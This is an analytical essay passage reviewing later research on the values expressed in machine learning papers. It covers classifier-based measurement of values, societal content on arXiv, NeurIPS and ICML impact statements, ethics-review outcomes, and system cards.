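Birhane and colleagues have a reply to the claim that their argument condemns useful qualities. They object to values such as accuracy and efficiency "as currently defined", and say that researchers could define efficiency by how accessible it makes a technology instead of how far it lets them scale up. This answers the examples of cheap models and neglected languages well, since those examples show what the values could do if they were defined differently or used by other people. It also means they are claiming less.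 If the problem is how the values are defined, then finding efficiency in 84% of papers is weak evidence about power by itself, and their argument depends on how researchers used the word in a sample that ends in 2019.

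## Do later studies and newer papers show the same pattern?

The FAccT conference gave the study by Birhane and colleagues a distinguished paper award in 2022, and later researchers have mostly built on its scheme. Nobody appears to have published a full rebuttal. Published doubts concern the study's scope and method. Gupta, for example, asked for a wider set of annotators.

Some researchers cite "The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" for more than it shows. Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025), in *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, list it among their evidence that impact statements emphasise benefits and avoid harms, but all the papers it sampled predate the NeurIPS requirement for such statements. More useful responses have tried to measure values in far more than 100 papers by using software instead of human annotators.

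### Measuring values by computer

Birhane and colleagues made the first attempt, with the word-based classifiers they had used as a rough check on their ranking. They tested each classifier on 300 sentences it had not seen and scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of marked sentences that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found). For example, a classifier scores 0.5 if half of the sentences it marks uplift novelty and it finds half of all the sentences that do. Most of the classifiers scored about 0.5 or lower, and the one for unifying ideas scored 0. Performance was easier to detect because researchers express it in a small set of words such as "accurate" and "errors".

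Birhane and colleagues therefore tracked only performance, running those classifiers on NeurIPS papers back to 1987. They found that performance language had gradually become more common, though they say the trend needs checking. If it is real, researchers did not always argue for their work in this way, which supports the team's view that the field's norms could be different. But the classifiers were trained on papers published since 2008 and might miss older ways of praising a result. A paper also counted if a single sentence matched, so the figure would rise if papers got longer.

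Jiang and colleagues got better scores with a shorter list of ten values. They used word lists to find these values in 226,600 abstracts from 32 subfields of computer science, published between 2013 and 2022. F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, and the word lists scored higher than a prompted large language model for at least five values. The test set had only about 310 sentences, so the scores for rarer values must depend on few examples.

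A later study found that researchers in AI subfields such as computer vision emphasise performance, generalizability and novelty, three of the six leading values in the original study. Researchers in operating systems and computer architecture emphasise efficiency and performance. The emphasis on performance is not unique to machine learning, so an explanation of it probably has to cover computer architecture too. By contrast, researchers in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology and human-computer interaction, were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty, efficiency or simplicity.

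Seven of the ten values became more common in the abstracts of AI subfields over the ten years. Jiang and colleagues think researchers in these subfields have learned to state their values more clearly. The ten values include societal implications and a separate category for fairness, privacy and ethics, but Jiang and colleagues don't say whether either became more common. Abstracts are a poor place to look for these two values because researchers usually have room there only for the method and the main result.

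In *Research Borderlands*, Bhatt, August and Antoniak (2025) measured the same ten values in 81,178 paper introductions from 11 computing communities, using a new word list whose precision averaged 73%. They calculated the share of each introduction's sentences that express each value, then compared these profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions. Machine learning had a similarity of 0.88 to the other communities, and language processing had 0.97. By this measure, machine learning researchers justify their work much as other computing researchers do. However, the measure is not very sensitive to rare values, so two communities that both write mainly about performance and novelty will look alike even if one mentions society twice as often.

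Bhatt and colleagues also asked a language model to find sentences containing quantitative evidence. The share of such sentences varied least in machine learning, language processing and AI, which they take as a sign of a strong norm. But the average in machine learning was 0.47%, lower than the 0.63% elsewhere. A typical introduction has 33 sentences, so this is about one such sentence in every six introductions. Birhane and colleagues found quantitative evidence in 85% of papers, partly because they read more sections and partly because their annotators accepted a bare mention of experiments.

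*Research Borderlands* also includes interviews with ten researchers who write for several communities. Nine said they present a paper's contribution differently when they move it to a new audience. One said that writing the right way makes it "way more likely a paper with the same results gets accepted". This supports the original study's assumption that researchers write to win over reviewers. It also means that the values in a text can change while the research stays the same.

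### Societal questions in 100,000 papers

Markus and colleagues looked for societal content in 101,919 papers posted between 2014 and 2024 on arXiv, a public server for research papers. A language model extracted each paper's main research question from its title and abstract, and a classifier judged about 12% of these questions to be societal. Societal content fluctuated over the period without a clear trend, even as public concern about AI grew.

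Their use of "societal" is broader than "societal need" in the original study. It covers principles such as fairness, safety and privacy, but also subjects such as healthcare and misinformation. Medical imaging was one of the most frequent topics, and a paper on reading scans more accurately could count without explaining who needs the improvement. But their test is stricter in one respect, because a paper's main question has to be societal, while Birhane and colleagues gave some credit for a passing reference. The 12% therefore can't be compared directly with the 32% of papers in the original sample that stated a need.

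The choice of papers matters too. Markus and colleagues used four arXiv categories: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computational linguistics, and "Computers and Society", which is devoted to societal questions. They did not select papers from the machine learning category. Their classifier had an F1 score of 0.93, but they had chosen half of the annotated sentences from each field because they contained words such as "fairness". Societal sentences are rarer in ordinary text, so a larger share of the sentences the classifier flagged there would be false positives. One of their totals also looks wrong. They report that 26% of all sentences were societal, but the average was 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists, who wrote most of the papers, and no type of team averaged more than 20.9%.

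Teams that included social scientists or humanists focused on societal questions in 35% of their papers, while computer scientists working alone did so in only 8%. Even so, who wrote about society changed much more between 2014 and 2024 than how much anyone wrote about it. Computer scientists working alone increased their share of all societal sentences from 49% to 71%, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 26% to 4%. The computer scientists' share of all papers did not rise significantly over the period.

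Markus and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a shift towards applied work and the growth of computational social science, whose researchers may count as computer scientists. They also suggest that conference rules on impact statements may have worked. Their data can't separate these explanations, but there is more direct evidence about the rules.

### From required statements to a checklist

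NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in 2020 and dropped the requirement a year later. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) say it was replaced by encouragement to discuss negative impacts, a checklist, ethics guidelines, and a review process that could lead to rejection. They present the threat of rejection as new in 2021, but the 2020 call for papers already warned that a submission "may be rejected for ethical considerations", as quoted in a post on the forum GreaterWrong.

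The 2020 rule quickly got researchers to write about subjects that the original sample had avoided. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) counted the words in that year's statements and found "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times. The five most common words were still technical or general: learning, work, data, models and applications. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) found that some statements dealt mainly with technical consequences, such as an approximation failing without warning, and discussed only vaguely how these might affect society.

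Once the statement became optional, most researchers left it out. Liu and colleagues found one in 768 papers from 2021, or 32.9%. That is still far more than in the original sample, where 98% of papers did not mention harm, although Liu and colleagues searched all accepted papers and their appendices, and a statement can also deny that any harm is likely. They read a random 231 of the statements:

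- 36% discussed positive impacts, although the conference had asked about negative ones;
- 14% mentioned malicious users;
- 7.8% said that theoretical work has no societal impact;
- 11% proposed a way to reduce harm, and five papers (2.2%) put one into practice.

Few papers went through the new ethics review. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that their authors dealt with ethical problems, and rejected one. The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive".

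Reviewers also disagreed about what to flag. In an experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they had only three in common. Specialist ethics reviewers agreed more often, but among flagged papers with two ethics reviews, they still split on about 26%. Both reviewers saw no ethical issue in about 35% of these papers.

ICML later required an impact statement too, and offered default wording for researchers with little to say. Jessica Hullman (2024) reports in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that this wording said the work had many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Every paper at a conference could include that sentence without any researcher having considered a harm, so the number of impact statements is a poor measure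 of change.

Hullman blames weak incentives to be frank, uncertainty about how reviewers use the statements, researchers' lack of training in social questions, and the habit of writing statements at the last minute. She proposes that researchers cite existing critical work when they discuss related research. One reader replied that this would only produce the same citations copied from paper to paper. The reader suggested a randomized test in which half of the papers at a conference omit the statement. Such a test would give much better evidence than is available now about whether the statements affect research.

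### What researchers write in 2025 and 2026

On the current NeurIPS checklist, researchers state whether their paper discusses both positive and negative societal impacts. They answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" (which officially means that the work has no societal impact) and add a short justification. Under the guidelines, they should point out any direct path to a harmful use, but they need not point out that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. ICML's *Research Ethics* similarly does not require researchers to give a comprehensive account of the speculative risks of general-purpose methods. Under these rules, many of the papers on general methods in the original sample could still leave out harm, but a paper on a face-swapping method could not.

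Four recent papers show how little the answers themselves reveal:

| Paper | Answer | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) | Yes | The work is mostly theoretical and raises no societal concern |
| *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) | Yes | People could cite its results as proof that a model is reliable, instead of testing the model |
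| *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) | No | Impacts are indirect and depend on later uses |
| Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* | N/A | The method could speed up AI development and shares its risks, but none is specific to this work |

The paper on reasoning answers "Yes" and names a particular misuse that follows from its own results, which is what the question is meant to draw out. The paper on diffusion models, a kind of image generator, also answers "Yes" but names no particular misuse. Rudoler and colleagues answer "N/A" but acknowledge a general risk, so their justification would probably rank above the diffusion paper's on the original study's scale. Four papers are too few to show how common each kind of answer is, but they do show that anyone surveying the answers would have to read the justifications as well as count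 the answers.

### Do ethics reviews change the research?

Researchers can disclose more without changing what they study or how. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, tested this at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. Reviewers had flagged 2,498 submissions for ethics, of which 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched for later versions of the rejected and withdrawn papers, confirmed 446 by reading each alongside the original, and checked whether the researchers had changed what the reviewer objected to.

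| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

In 83% of cases, the methods and procedures stayed the same. The other 17% included new safety evaluations, consent procedures and limits on access to data. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. One researcher they interviewed compared peer review to a "coin flip", but only three of the 25 researchers they invited agreed to an interview.

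Some flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS figures suggest, and researchers would be right to ignore those, so the 83% is not a failure rate. The study also leaves out projects that researchers abandoned after a flag and flagged papers that ICLR accepted. It also doesn't compare ethical objections with technical ones. If researchers ignore most technical criticism after a rejection too, the result is evidence about peer review more than about ethics. But the 17% may overestimate the reviewers' influence, since some of those researchers could have changed their methods for other reasons.

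ICML and NeurIPS now also have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting a new method. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) used a language model to classify 191 of these papers. They found that 75% proposed changes to an existing practice, such as a benchmark or a way of evaluating models, and only 17% proposed a new direction for the field. Birhane and colleagues had found that influential papers seldom criticised the datasets or goals of earlier work, so the tracks give researchers a place to publish criticism that was rare in those papers. But much of this criticism is about measuring systems better, and a separate track may not change what reviewers reward in ordinary papers.

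### Research outside the conferences

All of these studies examine public papers. Markus and colleagues acknowledge that arXiv leaves out much of the work done in companies, governments and armed forces. This gap matters more now that companies produce nearly all notable models. The leading laboratories keep some of their research unpublished, so studies of highly cited papers miss it, even if many people use products built on it.

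These laboratories discuss risk largely in system cards, which are released with a model and describe its abilities, testing and safeguards. Repeating the original study with only ICML and NeurIPS papers would therefore miss some of the most influential methods and much of what their developers write about harm. It would still provide good evidence of what reviewers at those conferences reward.

System cards are not a substitute for impact statements, though, because a company writes them about its own product, usually after building it, and no conference reviewer decides whether they are adequate. Researchers could grade them on the two scales Birhane and colleagues used for papers, which cover societal need and discussion of harm. The cards would surely score far higher than the papers on discussion of harm. Scoring well on societal need would be harder, because a card can describe a model's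 dangers at length without explaining why anyone needed the model.
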